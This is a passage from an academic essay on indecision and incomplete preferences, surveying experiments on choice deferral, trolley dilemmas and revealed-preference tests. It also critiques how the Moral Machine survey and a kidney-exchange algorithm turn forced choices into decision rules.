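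The students were advising doctors in a story and had no responsibility of their own to escape, so these results may not count against the idea that people use coins to escape responsibility. The judge was responsible for his decision, and he was reprimanded for using a coin. Others object to a coin because nobody has to answer for the result, and people who have to decide may want one for the same reason. Across their experiments, Keren and Teigen also found that a coin repelled people more than the general idea of using a random device, but that it could be acceptable as protection against a decision-maker who might be biased.

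In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set something sacred such as a life against money, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred thing against another. Some participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a boy's expensive liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Others read about an administrator who could save only one of two sick boys. Participants thought worse of the first administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy, but thought better of the second for doing so, whichever boy he saved.

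Sophie's choice is a tragic trade-off. Perhaps flipping a coin seems wrong there because it makes the decision look easy, when observers want to see that it was hard. That would fit the students' answers, although Keren and Teigen's first experiments did not test it. It would also mean that people can hesitate for opposite reasons. A person may refuse to compare a life with a sum of money because they find the answer obvious and the question offensive, but refuse to choose between two boys because they have no answer.

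### "Who am I to decide?"

The most direct evidence for the wish to avoid responsibility comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Moral choices*, Gangemi and Mancini (2013) think some people leave the switch alone because they follow a principle of "do not play God". Cass Sunstein proposed the principle earlier, and Waytz and Young (2019) note that he regards the aversion to playing God as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that guides moral judgment.

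Gangemi and Mancini ran two studies, which they describe as preliminary. In the first, they asked participants to explain their choices. Those who left the switch alone spoke of not interfering with the natural order, or asked who they were to decide who lives and who dies. Those who pulled it said that one death was better than five. In the second study, participants who imagined an authority nearby, such as a judge or a police officer, tended to prefer inaction, while those who imagined standing close to the five people tended to pull the switch.

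The second study changed two things at once, so some of the difference may be due to sympathy with the five people rather than deference to the judge. The explanations in the first study have a different weakness, since people may give them to justify a choice they made for other reasons. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die has a firm view about what to do, but she may still say "who am I to decide?"

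Later work has mostly supported the idea. Mancini and Gangemi distinguish guilt about harming someone from guilt about breaking a moral rule, which they call deontological guilt. They report that inducing deontological guilt made people more likely to leave the switch alone, and that D'Olimpio and Mancini confirmed this and ruled out shame as the explanation. Migliore and colleagues again found that people were more willing to act when they imagined the victims nearby than when they imagined an authority nearby. These studies extend the original ones but are not exact replications, and Francesco Mancini contributed to several of them.

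*Is saving lives your task or God's?* describes three studies of religious belief and inaction, whose participants included American Christians and Israeli Jews. Beliefs about whether God or human beings are responsible helped to explain which religious participants favoured inaction. In the third study, inaction became more appealing on Sundays, when religion is more on people's minds, but only to those who believed in a God who intervenes and takes responsibility. These people may literally believe that the decision isn't theirs.

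None of this shows how people would use a coin. In the trolley problem, a person who refuses to decide knows that the five will die. The mine has no such default, because the drill has to go somewhere. If Sophie refuses to choose, she loses both children. Someone who would never touch the trolley's switch might still name a child, drill for Ana or ask for a coin.

### Whether a refusal hides a preference

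Suppose a bystander leaves the switch alone and says it isn't her place to decide. She probably doesn't prefer five deaths to one. If she heard about a runaway trolley in another city, she would surely hope it had killed one person rather than five. On this view, she has an ordinary preference between the outcomes but objects to bringing about the better one herself.

*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* shows that people's judgments of actions can differ greatly from their rankings of outcomes. In one of its studies, participants thought it acceptable to do nothing and let five people die rather than one. In another, with 100 participants, people thought it unacceptable to pull a switch that would kill five people instead of one. The possible outcomes were the same in both studies, but participants were judging what the person did. A researcher who read their answers as a ranking of outcomes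 would find the ranking inconsistent.

Mancini and Mancini (2015), in *Do not play God*, found a similar gap in a game about money. Participants decided on behalf of other people whether to accept or reject proposed divisions of a sum. As feelings of deontological guilt increased, participants became more likely to accept uneven splits of 30 to 70. Yet Mancini and Mancini found no difference between groups in how fair people judged the offers to be. Guilt seems to have left people's view of the offers alone and made them less willing to act on it for someone else. (A fairness judgment isn't quite a preference about what should happen, since rejecting an offer in this kind of game normally leaves both sides with nothing.)

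When Sophie refuses to choose, she may have no preference between her children. Suppose the guard had made the choice himself, without asking her. If she were asked afterwards which child she had hoped he would spare, she might still have no answer. Avoiding responsibility couldn't explain this, because her answer could no longer affect what happened.

When Sophie names a child, she reveals that she would rather lose one child than both. That preference explains why she gives a name, but not why she gives that name. If she had no other reason, she was picking, and she might have said the other name a moment later. People who "plump" for one side of a dilemma, to use the word from Blackburn's title, also tend to see it afterwards as the only choice they could have made. A parent questioned years later might therefore sincerely report a preference that she didn't have at the time.

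So the answer differs from person to person, and it helps to ask about the outcome and the decision separately. An interviewer could ask the leader of the rescue team whom she would hope to see saved if somebody else were in charge, and then who should decide. If she only wants to avoid responsibility, she will name Ana and then say that headquarters should decide. Sophie could not say which of her children she would hope to see saved if somebody else were choosing.

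## Shoppers and gamblers who may put off a choice

Shopping is a convenient way to study indecision because a shopper can go home with nothing, whereas the leader of a rescue team has to send the drill somewhere. Someone who can't decide between two stereos can leave the shop without saying she is undecided or tossing a coin, and a researcher can count how many people leave. The stakes are also low enough for experimenters to use real goods and real money.

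Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, retell the economist Thomas Schelling's story about going to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children. The shop had two attractive ones. He found it hard to choose and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if the shop had not had the other.

### One CD player or two

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, tested this kind of situation in an experiment. Students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale while they were thinking of buying a CD player. They could buy something or wait to learn more about the various models. The offers varied between groups.

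| Offer | Would buy the Sony | Would buy the Aiwa | Would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99 | 66% | not offered | 34% |
| The Sony at $99 and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, both on sale | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The Sony at $99 and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

A second good offer made students more likely to wait, and a second bad one made them less likely to.

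People who choose by a fixed ranking cannot behave like this. Suppose each student ranks the Sony, the better Aiwa and waiting. A student who would buy the Sony on its own ranks it above waiting, so she still won't wait when the Aiwa is added, though she may buy the Aiwa instead. A student who would have waited may now buy the Aiwa. The share who wait can therefore stay at 34% or fall, but it cannot rise to 46%.

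Adding noise to the ranking doesn't explain these choices. In a random utility model, a new option can never make an old one more popular. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three or more options is stricter, since it also keeps the ratio between any two options' choice probabilities fixed whatever else is on offer. But the ratio of students who waited to students who bought the Sony rose from about 0.5 with the Sony alone to 1.7 with both good players on sale.

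The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The first two groups had about 120 students each, and a gap of 12 points between groups of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. The drop from 34% to 24% is even weaker evidence, because only 62 students saw the inferior Aiwa.

Tversky and Shafir attributed the pattern to conflict. A single good player on sale for one day gives a shopper a clear reason to buy. With two good players, the reasons for one conflict with the reasons for the other, and she may find it hard to justify choosing either. An inferior alternative doesn't create this conflict, and it gives her another reason to choose the Sony.

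Another explanation is that two bargains in one window may suggest that bargains are common, so it makes sense to keep looking. Tversky and Shafir tried to rule this out by showing participants all twelve options in advance, so that the pair on offer gave them no new information. Some then chose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, which are worth $9.75 and $10.50 on average. Others chose between the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Participants in both groups could pay $1 to add another bet, drawn at random from the list, and the experimenters played out the chosen bets for money. A parallel version used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus.

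On average, participants asked for another option 64% of the time when the two bets on offer conflicted and 40% of the time when one was clearly better. That better bet was also in the conflicting pair, so someone who compares the best available bet with what she expects to gain from searching has no more reason to search when the bets conflict.

In another experiment, eighty students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could then swap the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the prize was a metal pen, 75% swapped, but only 47% did when they could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones. Those who declined were keeping cash, not waiting for a better sale, so expectations about future bargains cannot explain the difference.

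Conflict between reasons can also distort answers when people can't put off a choice. Shafir and colleagues describe an imaginary custody case that 170 people judged. Parent A was average in every way. Parent B had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. 64% chose parent B when asked who should get custody, and 55% chose parent B when asked who should be denied it. Shafir and colleagues think people look for merits when they award something and for faults when they refuse it, and parent B had more of both. A researcher who forced a choice would therefore have found a majority for parent B with the first question and for parent A with the second.

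### Other reasons to leave the shop

Tversky and Shafir argued that people put off choices because of trade-offs between attributes, such as price against quality. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, suspected that shoppers hesitate whenever two products are close in overall appeal, regardless of how many trade-offs are involved. He asked students to imagine buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. The students could buy, ask for more information or look for other brands.

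Averaged over the four products, 41% of people put off the purchase when they saw one attractive item. That rose to a little over 50% with an equally attractive rival and fell to about 28% with an inferior one. Whether the equally attractive rival differed on two features or four had no significant effect, although four features mean more trade-offs. With another set of products, a rival with only minor differences also raised deferral by 11 points. If trade-offs made people hesitate, more and larger ones should have increased deferral further.

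Dhar then ran a version in which 300 students saw all five alternatives beforehand, so that every group knew the same things about the market. On average, 36% put off choosing when offered one attractive product, 47% when offered two, and 18% when offered one attractive and one inferior product.

In a third study, 30 students thought aloud while they chose. Those who put off choosing between two equally attractive products voiced an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other. Those who bought something voiced an average of 2.6 about the product they chose and 1.4 about the other. The undecided students also thought more in total, which suggests that they weren't avoiding effort. However, their indecision may have caused their balanced remarks, rather than the other way round.

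Dhar does not treat this indecision as indifference. He also found that the closeness of the products mattered much less once people had practised putting a money value on the differences. So at least some of these shoppers, like the diner who has tasted neither dish, had a gap in their preferences because they hadn't yet worked out how much the differences were worth to them.

Other people may know what the differences are worth and still hate giving anything up. In *Choosing to Avoid*, Luce (1998) studied choices such as buying a car, where buyers must decide how much safety to give up for other benefits. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on (Luce 1998)*, Luce compared painful attributes such as safety with milder ones such as styling, and told some participants to picture the consequences vividly. In her two experiments, people facing more emotional decisions more often chose an option that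 let them avoid the decision, such as keeping what they already had. In the first experiment, people who chose such an option reported less negative emotion afterwards.

Luce's participants were apparently avoiding the trade-off itself. Leaving things as they are is easy, but they do not seem to have been saving themselves the effort of thinking, since longer response times went together with avoidance in Luce's second experiment. An unpleasant state of mind is not enough to cause avoidance either. In *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016), fear unrelated to the choice made people more likely to choose.

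People can also put off a decision merely because it is important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost them money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options, but it disappeared when one option was clearly dominant. An "undecided" answer in a moral survey may therefore not mean that the options are close. Respondents may avoid choosing who should live simply because the question is so important.

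People may put off a choice because nothing on offer is good enough. In *To Choose or Not to Choose* (1984), Dan Zakay studied people deciding whether to accept a single alternative. He suggested that they compare it with an ideal one and accept it if it comes close enough. On this account, adding a second option doesn't make people less likely to choose, and it may be good enough when the first is not.

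Mochon (2013), in *Single-Option Aversion*, found that people who see only one product want to look for others, even if they would be happy to buy it. A University of Chicago press release, *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product* (2013), gives the example of a shopper who will buy a Sony DVD player when it is next to a competing model but not when it is the only one. Mochon also reports that the effect depended on people wanting to search and did not come from anything they learned from the extra options.

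This is the opposite of the result with the CD players, where a good rival made people less likely to buy. Both results could be true. A second product may help the shopper by giving her something to compare the first with, but she may also dislike having to choose between them. Which effect is larger could depend on the product and the shopper. But since this explanation allows deferral to go up or down, it isn't much use until somebody can predict which will happen.

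Having too many options may also deter people from choosing, an effect psychologists call choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options*, reviewed 63 experimental conditions and report that some studies found strong overload, others found none, and others found that more choice helped. Overload is unlikely to explain the CD player result, which involved only two models.

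### Forty replications

Much of this evidence now looks doubtful. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) revisits the published data and reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants in all. Some repeated the original experiments directly and others tested the same ideas in new ways. They compared one good option with two, a competing option with a dominated one, and hard trade-offs with easy ones, as Luce had. The results cast doubt on whether any of these effects can be reproduced reliably. Simonson had also co-written *Reason-based choice*.

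The new studies averaged nearly 670 participants each, against about 245 in the first two CD-player groups combined, so they should carry more weight. They show that adding a good rival or a painful trade-off does not reliably increase deferral, though some shoppers may still leave a shop torn between two encyclopedias. If the link is that unreliable when researchers create the conflict on purpose, it would be rash to infer a conflict between the options from a high rate of "undecided" answers.

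The case against fixed rankings also gets weaker. If shoppers follow fixed rankings, adding a product to a shop cannot make more of them wait. But it is much less certain than it seemed in 1992 that shoppers in general break this rule.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Economists mostly distrust what people say about their state of mind. Instead, they ask how a person's choices from several different offers would differ depending on whether she was indifferent or had a gap in her preferences, which they call "indecisiveness".

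Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok gave a test of this kind in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), which extends the small-improvement argument about the graduate's two careers to whole sets of options. Two shoppers would each accept either the $99 Sony or the $169 Aiwa, but one is indifferent between the two players and the other can't compare them. Both would rather pay $99 than $109 for the Sony. The table lists what each would accept.

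| On offer | Indifferent shopper | Shopper with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99, Aiwa | Either | Either |
| Sony at $99, Sony at $109 | Sony at $99 | Sony at $99 |
| Sony at $109, Aiwa | Aiwa only | Either |
| All three | Sony at $99 or Aiwa | Sony at $99 or Aiwa |

The shoppers differ only in the third row. The $10 increase in the Sony's price works like the law firm's raise. It decides the choice only for the shopper who was indifferent.

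The shopper with a gap violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rationality. If she is willing to take option X when Y is available, the axiom requires her to be willing to take X whenever X is available and she is willing to take Y. In the third row she will take the $109 Sony when the Aiwa is available. In the fourth, where both are on offer, she will take the Aiwa but not the $109 Sony.

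Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker rule. An option has to be acceptable only if, for each acceptable option in the set, there is some offer including both from which she would take the first option. The $109 Sony passes this test against the Aiwa but not against the $99 Sony, so she may turn it down in the fourth row. Her choices therefore satisfy the rule. She chooses like somebody who would take any option that nothing else on offer beats, which is what Sen recommended for the donkey.

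In practice, it is hard to observe that a shopper would accept either of two CD players, because she normally buys only one. A researcher who sees her buy the Aiwa in the third row doesn't know what else she would have accepted, and so can't tell whether she has a gap.

If people who are willing to take either option chose at random, their repeated choices would show both. An old experiment by Paul Slovic, which Shafir and colleagues describe, suggests that they may not. Slovic showed people pairs of gift packages made up of cash and coupons, with one amount missing, and asked them to fill in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. A week later, they chose between the packages they had made equal. About 88% chose the package that offered more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Perhaps the amounts they filled in didn't reflect what they really thought,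 which is also one way to read the beach clean-up experiment. Or they may have broken the tie in a way that was easy to justify. In either case, a researcher would be wrong to assume that equal options attract equal numbers of people.

Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid study repeated choices in *Indifference, Indecisiveness, Experimentation, and Stochastic Choice* (2022). A person may choose differently on different occasions because she is indifferent, indecisive, or experimenting. Suppose that she buys the Aiwa on half of her visits when the Sony costs $99. If she was indifferent, she should buy the Aiwa every time once the Sony costs $109. If she is indecisive, she may keep buying each of them some of the time, and the exact proportion need not mean anything. If she is experimenting, her choices should settle down once she has tried both players. An analyst who knows only that she split her purchases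 evenly cannot tell which of the three explains her choices.

Whether a shopper leaves without buying gives a further clue to how she chooses. Georgios Gerasimou's *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2018) models each of the three causes in its title separately. An indecisive shopper buys only if she finds one product at least as good as every other. A fussy shopper has a complete ranking but buys her favourite only if it is good enough. An overloaded shopper also has a complete ranking but gives up when the offer becomes too complicated. In the simplest versions of these models, one can tell the shoppers apart by adding a product to the offer.

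| The shop adds | Indecisive shopper | Fussy shopper | Overloaded shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good rival to a product she would have bought | May leave | Still buys | Leaves if this is one product too many |
| A plainly worse rival to a product she would have bought | Still buys | Still buys | Leaves if this is one product too many |
| Something better than everything she was about to walk away from | Buys it | Buys it if it is good enough | Still leaves |

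The original CD-player results fit the indecisive shopper best, because only a good rival increased waiting. But in all three models, adding a worse rival can never make someone who would have left buy the original product, and Dhar found that an inferior product raised purchases by 14 points in his first study. The models also can't explain Mochon's shoppers if they reject a Sony offered alone but buy the same Sony when it is next to a competitor. Real shoppers seem to care about having something to compare, which none of these models includes.

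A researcher could avoid these inferences by offering more possible answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) follow Eliaz and Ok in adding "equivalent" and "incomparable" to the two strict answers. They want computer systems to learn from such answers when goals conflict, as speed and safety do in driving. They say that current practical methods discard the pairs that people cannot compare. They expect people to answer "equivalent" when two options match on every goal and "incomparable" when each is far better than the other on at least one. Dhar's shoppers complicate this, since small differences between products delayed them about as much as larger ones did. People can also answer "incomparable" for reasons unrelated to conflicting goals, such as incomplete data or ambiguous questions, which Drago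 and colleagues mention but set aside.

### Paying to wait and paying for a coin

Answers to hypothetical questions have no consequences, so economists have also used real stakes to test for gaps in people's preferences. Each of their designs rules out some other explanation of indecision. Three such explanations are common. People may want to avoid the effort of deciding. They may expect to know more later, which gives them a reason to wait. Or they may be hedging, which means they prefer a mixture of the two options to either one.

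In *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants pay a small cost to postpone a choice between gambles and sure amounts of money. An indifferent person should refuse to pay, because she would be just as happy with either option now. Avoiding effort doesn't explain paying well either, since anyone who postpones the decision still has to make it later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. However, their design is less able to rule out the possibility that participants paid because they saw value in waiting. A participant who thinks she will see the matter more clearly next week has a sensible reason to pay, even if no new facts will arrive.

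Some people will apparently pay to put off a choice even when it is hard to see how waiting would help them decide. Shafir and colleagues describe students who imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, a day before the exam results, but they could pay $5 to keep it open until the results came out. Of the students who weren't told how they had done, 61% would pay. Other students were told that they had passed or that they had failed, and 54% of those who passed and 57% of those who failed would buy the holiday at once. Tversky and Shafir took this to mean that many would pay for news that wasn't going to change their decision. The figures don't quite prove this, because they come from different students. As few as 11% might buy the holiday whether they passed or failed, and for everyone else the result could have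 mattered.

In the same experiment, 30% or 31% of the students who already knew their result would still pay $5 to put off the decision. They had no news to wait for, so they were paying for time to think, or for time in which they didn't have to decide. Their payments were hypothetical, however, unlike those of Danan and Ziegelmeyer's participants.

In Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl's *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019), participants chose between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. Suppose the unknown bet stays the same while the chance of winning the known one rises step by step. An indifferent person should be willing to leave the choice to chance at one step at most, but someone with a gap in her preferences may do so over a range of steps. Since the device decides at once, the value of waiting doesn't affect the decision.

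Hedging could produce the same range, however. A person with complete preferences may rank the mixture first, the known bet second and the unknown bet third. If the known bet improves slightly, she will probably still prefer the mixture. So the test is good at ruling out indifference, but it doesn't distinguish incomplete preferences from a preference for mixtures. A survey that offers "flip a coin" has the same weakness.

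In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva showed that a liking for randomization is a real possibility. When a question comes up again later, people may answer differently because they forgot their first answer, made a slip or changed their minds. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also asked the same question several times in a row, and told participants beforehand that they would. A large majority still gave different answers to some of the repeated questions. Forgetting cannot explain this, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within a minute.

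A participant who answers "A" twice and "B" once, when any of her answers might determine her payment, has in effect chosen a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A. She may prefer this lottery to either option, in which case she is hedging and her preferences are complete. Or she may be unable to compare A with B and see no reason to stick to one of them. The experiment shows that people vary their answers on purpose, so not every change of answer should be treated as random error, but it doesn't show why they do it.

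*Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, including Gerasimou, did not use coins. Participants chose among real goods. In one treatment they had to choose every time, and in the other they could pay a small cost to defer. Choices were generally more consistent with one another when participants could defer. This would be expected if deferral removes comparisons for which a person has no preference, since someone forced to make those comparisons may give answers that clash with her others. But people who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves, which may explain part of the difference. The small cost discourages people who are merely indifferent from deferring, but it may not discourage those who would pay to avoid thinking.

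In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked participants to rank gambles and let them say directly when they couldn't rank some of them. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each participant's preferences from the answers and based payment on the estimate, which gave participants a reason to be truthful. Saying "I can't rank these" didn't get participants a coin toss or more time, so neither hedging nor the value of waiting explains it well. About 40% of participants reported at least some incompleteness, though they did so infrequently. They would presumably have done so more often if they had just wanted to avoid the effort of ranking.

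Participants reported being undecided about as often when they knew the exact odds, which suggests that their indecision came more from not knowing how much they liked the gambles than from not knowing how likely they were to win. Nielsen and Rigotti saw more inconsistencies and reversals when they forced participants to choose, much as Costa-Gomes and colleagues had.

They also looked for gaps that people hadn't reported but that their other answers suggested, and found signs of them in up to 98% of participants. The difference between this figure and the 40% who reported gaps depends largely on what one counts as a gap. Somebody who contradicts herself may have a gap that she failed to notice, or she may have a preference and have made a mistake. For monetary gambles, then, it is fairly safe to say that a large minority of people have some gaps that they know about, but how many more have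 gaps without knowing it is still a matter of interpretation.

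## The Moral Machine, a survey without a third answer

Nielsen and Rigotti let participants say that they couldn't rank some gambles, but the Moral Machine website gave its visitors no such option, even though it asked them who should live and who should die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the site in June 2016 to learn how people want self-driving cars to behave when a fatal crash is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

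### Thirteen crashes

A visitor saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group of characters. In the other, it swerved and killed another group. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters, including a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The site asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and the visitor clicked on an outcome. Each session had thirteen dilemmas.

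Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The attributes were gender, age, fitness, social status, the number of characters, and whether the characters were humans or pets. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

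The Moral Machine had no button for a tie, for "I can't decide" or for a random choice, so a visitor with no preference had to click on one of the outcomes or leave the site. Leaving is weak evidence of indecision because people close web pages for many reasons. Users opted out of 43,979 of the 2.86 million completed sessions, but the researchers did not ask them why.

Awad and colleagues measured the effect of an attribute as the probability that visitors spared characters who had it minus the probability that they spared characters who didn't, averaged over everything else in the scene. The effect of being young rather than elderly was 0.49. One side in these dilemmas was always younger, so visitors must have spared the younger side about 75% of the time. Their strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians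 who crossed legally and, less strongly, women, athletes and executives. They only slightly preferred to let the car stay on course, with an effect of 0.06.

An effect of 0.49 doesn't show how many people had a preference. It could arise if about 75% of visitors firmly favoured the young and 25% firmly favoured the old, or if 49% favoured the young and the other 51% had no view and clicked at random. The survey records a click as a choice whether or not the visitor had a preference, so no later analysis of the averages can show how many were undecided.

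Undecided people who click at random only make an effect smaller, but others may follow a habit. Those who always clicked on the left-hand picture did little harm to the results, because the site switched the sides at random. Those who always let the car stay on course would have looked like people who preferred inaction. The measured preference for inaction was so weak that they can't have given much more than 6% of the answers, unless other visitors leaned towards swerving.

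The size of an effect also depends on how many near-ties a survey includes. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a few dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, and left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species.

### From clicks to a driving rule

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad has said that the experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences. But he and two of his colleagues also helped to write a proposal for using the data to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors, or 14 each on average, and built a system in four steps:

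1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. A computer fits a random utility model, of the Thurstone-Mosteller kind, to each voter's answers. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of victims and their ages.
3. The computer averages the individual models into a single model of society.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

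The fourth step is very simple. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest utility in the summary model is always among the winners under any of the common voting rules. The proof requires only that the rule treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and that moving up in somebody's ranking never make an outcome lose. So the car can calculate the utility of each outcome and choose the highest, without running an election.

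The data from step 1 do not record the voters' indecision, and step 2 treats whatever they clicked on as a preference plus noise. Step 4 then discards how close a case was. If one outcome's utility is 0.01 higher than the other's, the model predicts that 50.4% of voters would favour it, and the car chooses it every time, just as it would if the figure were 99%. If two utilities are exactly equal, Noothigattu and colleagues assume a fixed tie-breaking scheme, such as alphabetical order.

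One defense of omitting a third answer is that a car has to do something, and the system would make these decisions only after every technical and legal option had failed. Arbitrary answers might also cancel out across a million voters if undecided people err in different directions. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier argument of this kind, that individuals' moral mistakes cancel out in the aggregate. But if most undecided people break ties in the same way, averaging preserves the error, and a larger survey only makes the result look more certain.

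### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers for a narrower purpose, to let the public's judgments break ties in a kidney exchange. In such an exchange, patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. When several sets tie for the most, the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

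Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which patient attributes a policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 people for it and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The researchers kept age, drinking habits and general health, and combined them into eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The analysis contains 8,092 comparisons, which is 289 times 28, so nobody left a pair blank.

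A Bradley-Terry model turned the answers into a score for each patient. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the heavy drinker over the 70-year-old, because 0.103 is about 60% of the sum of their two scores.

The algorithm always gives the kidney to the young drinker if nothing else separates the two sets of swaps. Freedman and colleagues also tried nearly equal weights, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order as the scores, and the results hardly changed. So only the ranking of the patients mattered. The survey doesn't record indecision, because everyone has to name a patient, and disagreement between respondents has no effect once the scores are ranked.

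In simulations of five years of matching, both algorithms found kidneys for about 62% of pairs, but with the new weights, the highest-scoring patients were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Most of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights for real patients.

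Unlike the Moral Machine, their first survey let people say that a policy should ignore an attribute, and most thought race was an unacceptable ground for priority. The second survey did not offer that option. Someone who thought age should not count still had to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who were otherwise identical.

### What happened when people could choose equality

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the Moral Machine had made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking one question about each attribute except species. Half the participants had to choose between, for example, killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly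 people equally".

The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. With the third option available, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. About 80% chose it for age and 97.9% for gender.

The result for gender also shows how people answer when they can't have the option they want. In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women. Bigman and Gray assigned people to the groups at random, so roughly 98% of the forced group would presumably have chosen equal treatment if they could. At most 12.3% of the group chose men, so at least 87% of the people who wanted equality must have chosen women rather than picking at random. An analyst who assumed that people without a preference split evenly would have concluded that an overwhelming majority wanted cars to spare women.

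A second study, with 843 Americans, changed the wording. The third option now had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Again most people wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. Both cars considered the situation, such as the number of people at risk, but only one also considered personal features such as age and gender. 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

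Awad and colleagues responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They objected that the word "kill" appears in the first two options of the original question but not in the third. They argued that the third option would attract fewer votes if it described the same policy by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that the less flattering wording of the second study had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

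The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, staying on course and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. For species, number, age and lawfulness, the most common position was away from the midpoint, consistent with the strong preferences people had shown in the dilemmas. Social status was the one clear conflict, because people had favoured executives in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

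### Where the two teams disagree

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status when given that option. Their results differed on lawfulness only under the first wording, and the second wording brought Bigman and Gray's result close to the slider result.

The data do conflict on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment of children and the elderly, whereas most slider users apparently did not. The flattering wording probably inflated the 80% figure. But the sliders were biased too, because each started at a position the software had estimated from the user's forced choices. A visitor who had kept saving children began with the slider on the children's side, and could move it a long way towards the middle without reaching equality. Awad and colleagues also looked separately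 at people who had moved a given slider, which excludes those who left it alone but doesn't remove the influence of the starting point. The samples also differed, since Moral Machine users were mostly men, and many were in their twenties or thirties. A study that gave a single representative sample a plainly worded third option and sliders with random starting positions could settle much of this.

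More data would not settle whether a choice in one crash is evidence of the policy a person wants. Awad and colleagues note that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it herself and decided by something else. She could, but if she always let the car stay on course, she would have appeared to care about inaction. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a survey forced people to choose between black and white victims. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would hardly show that people want racist cars. This seems right, and the sliders for social status support it. Awad and colleagues themselves say that users whose choices showed a bias on social status would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

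### Equal treatment is not indecision

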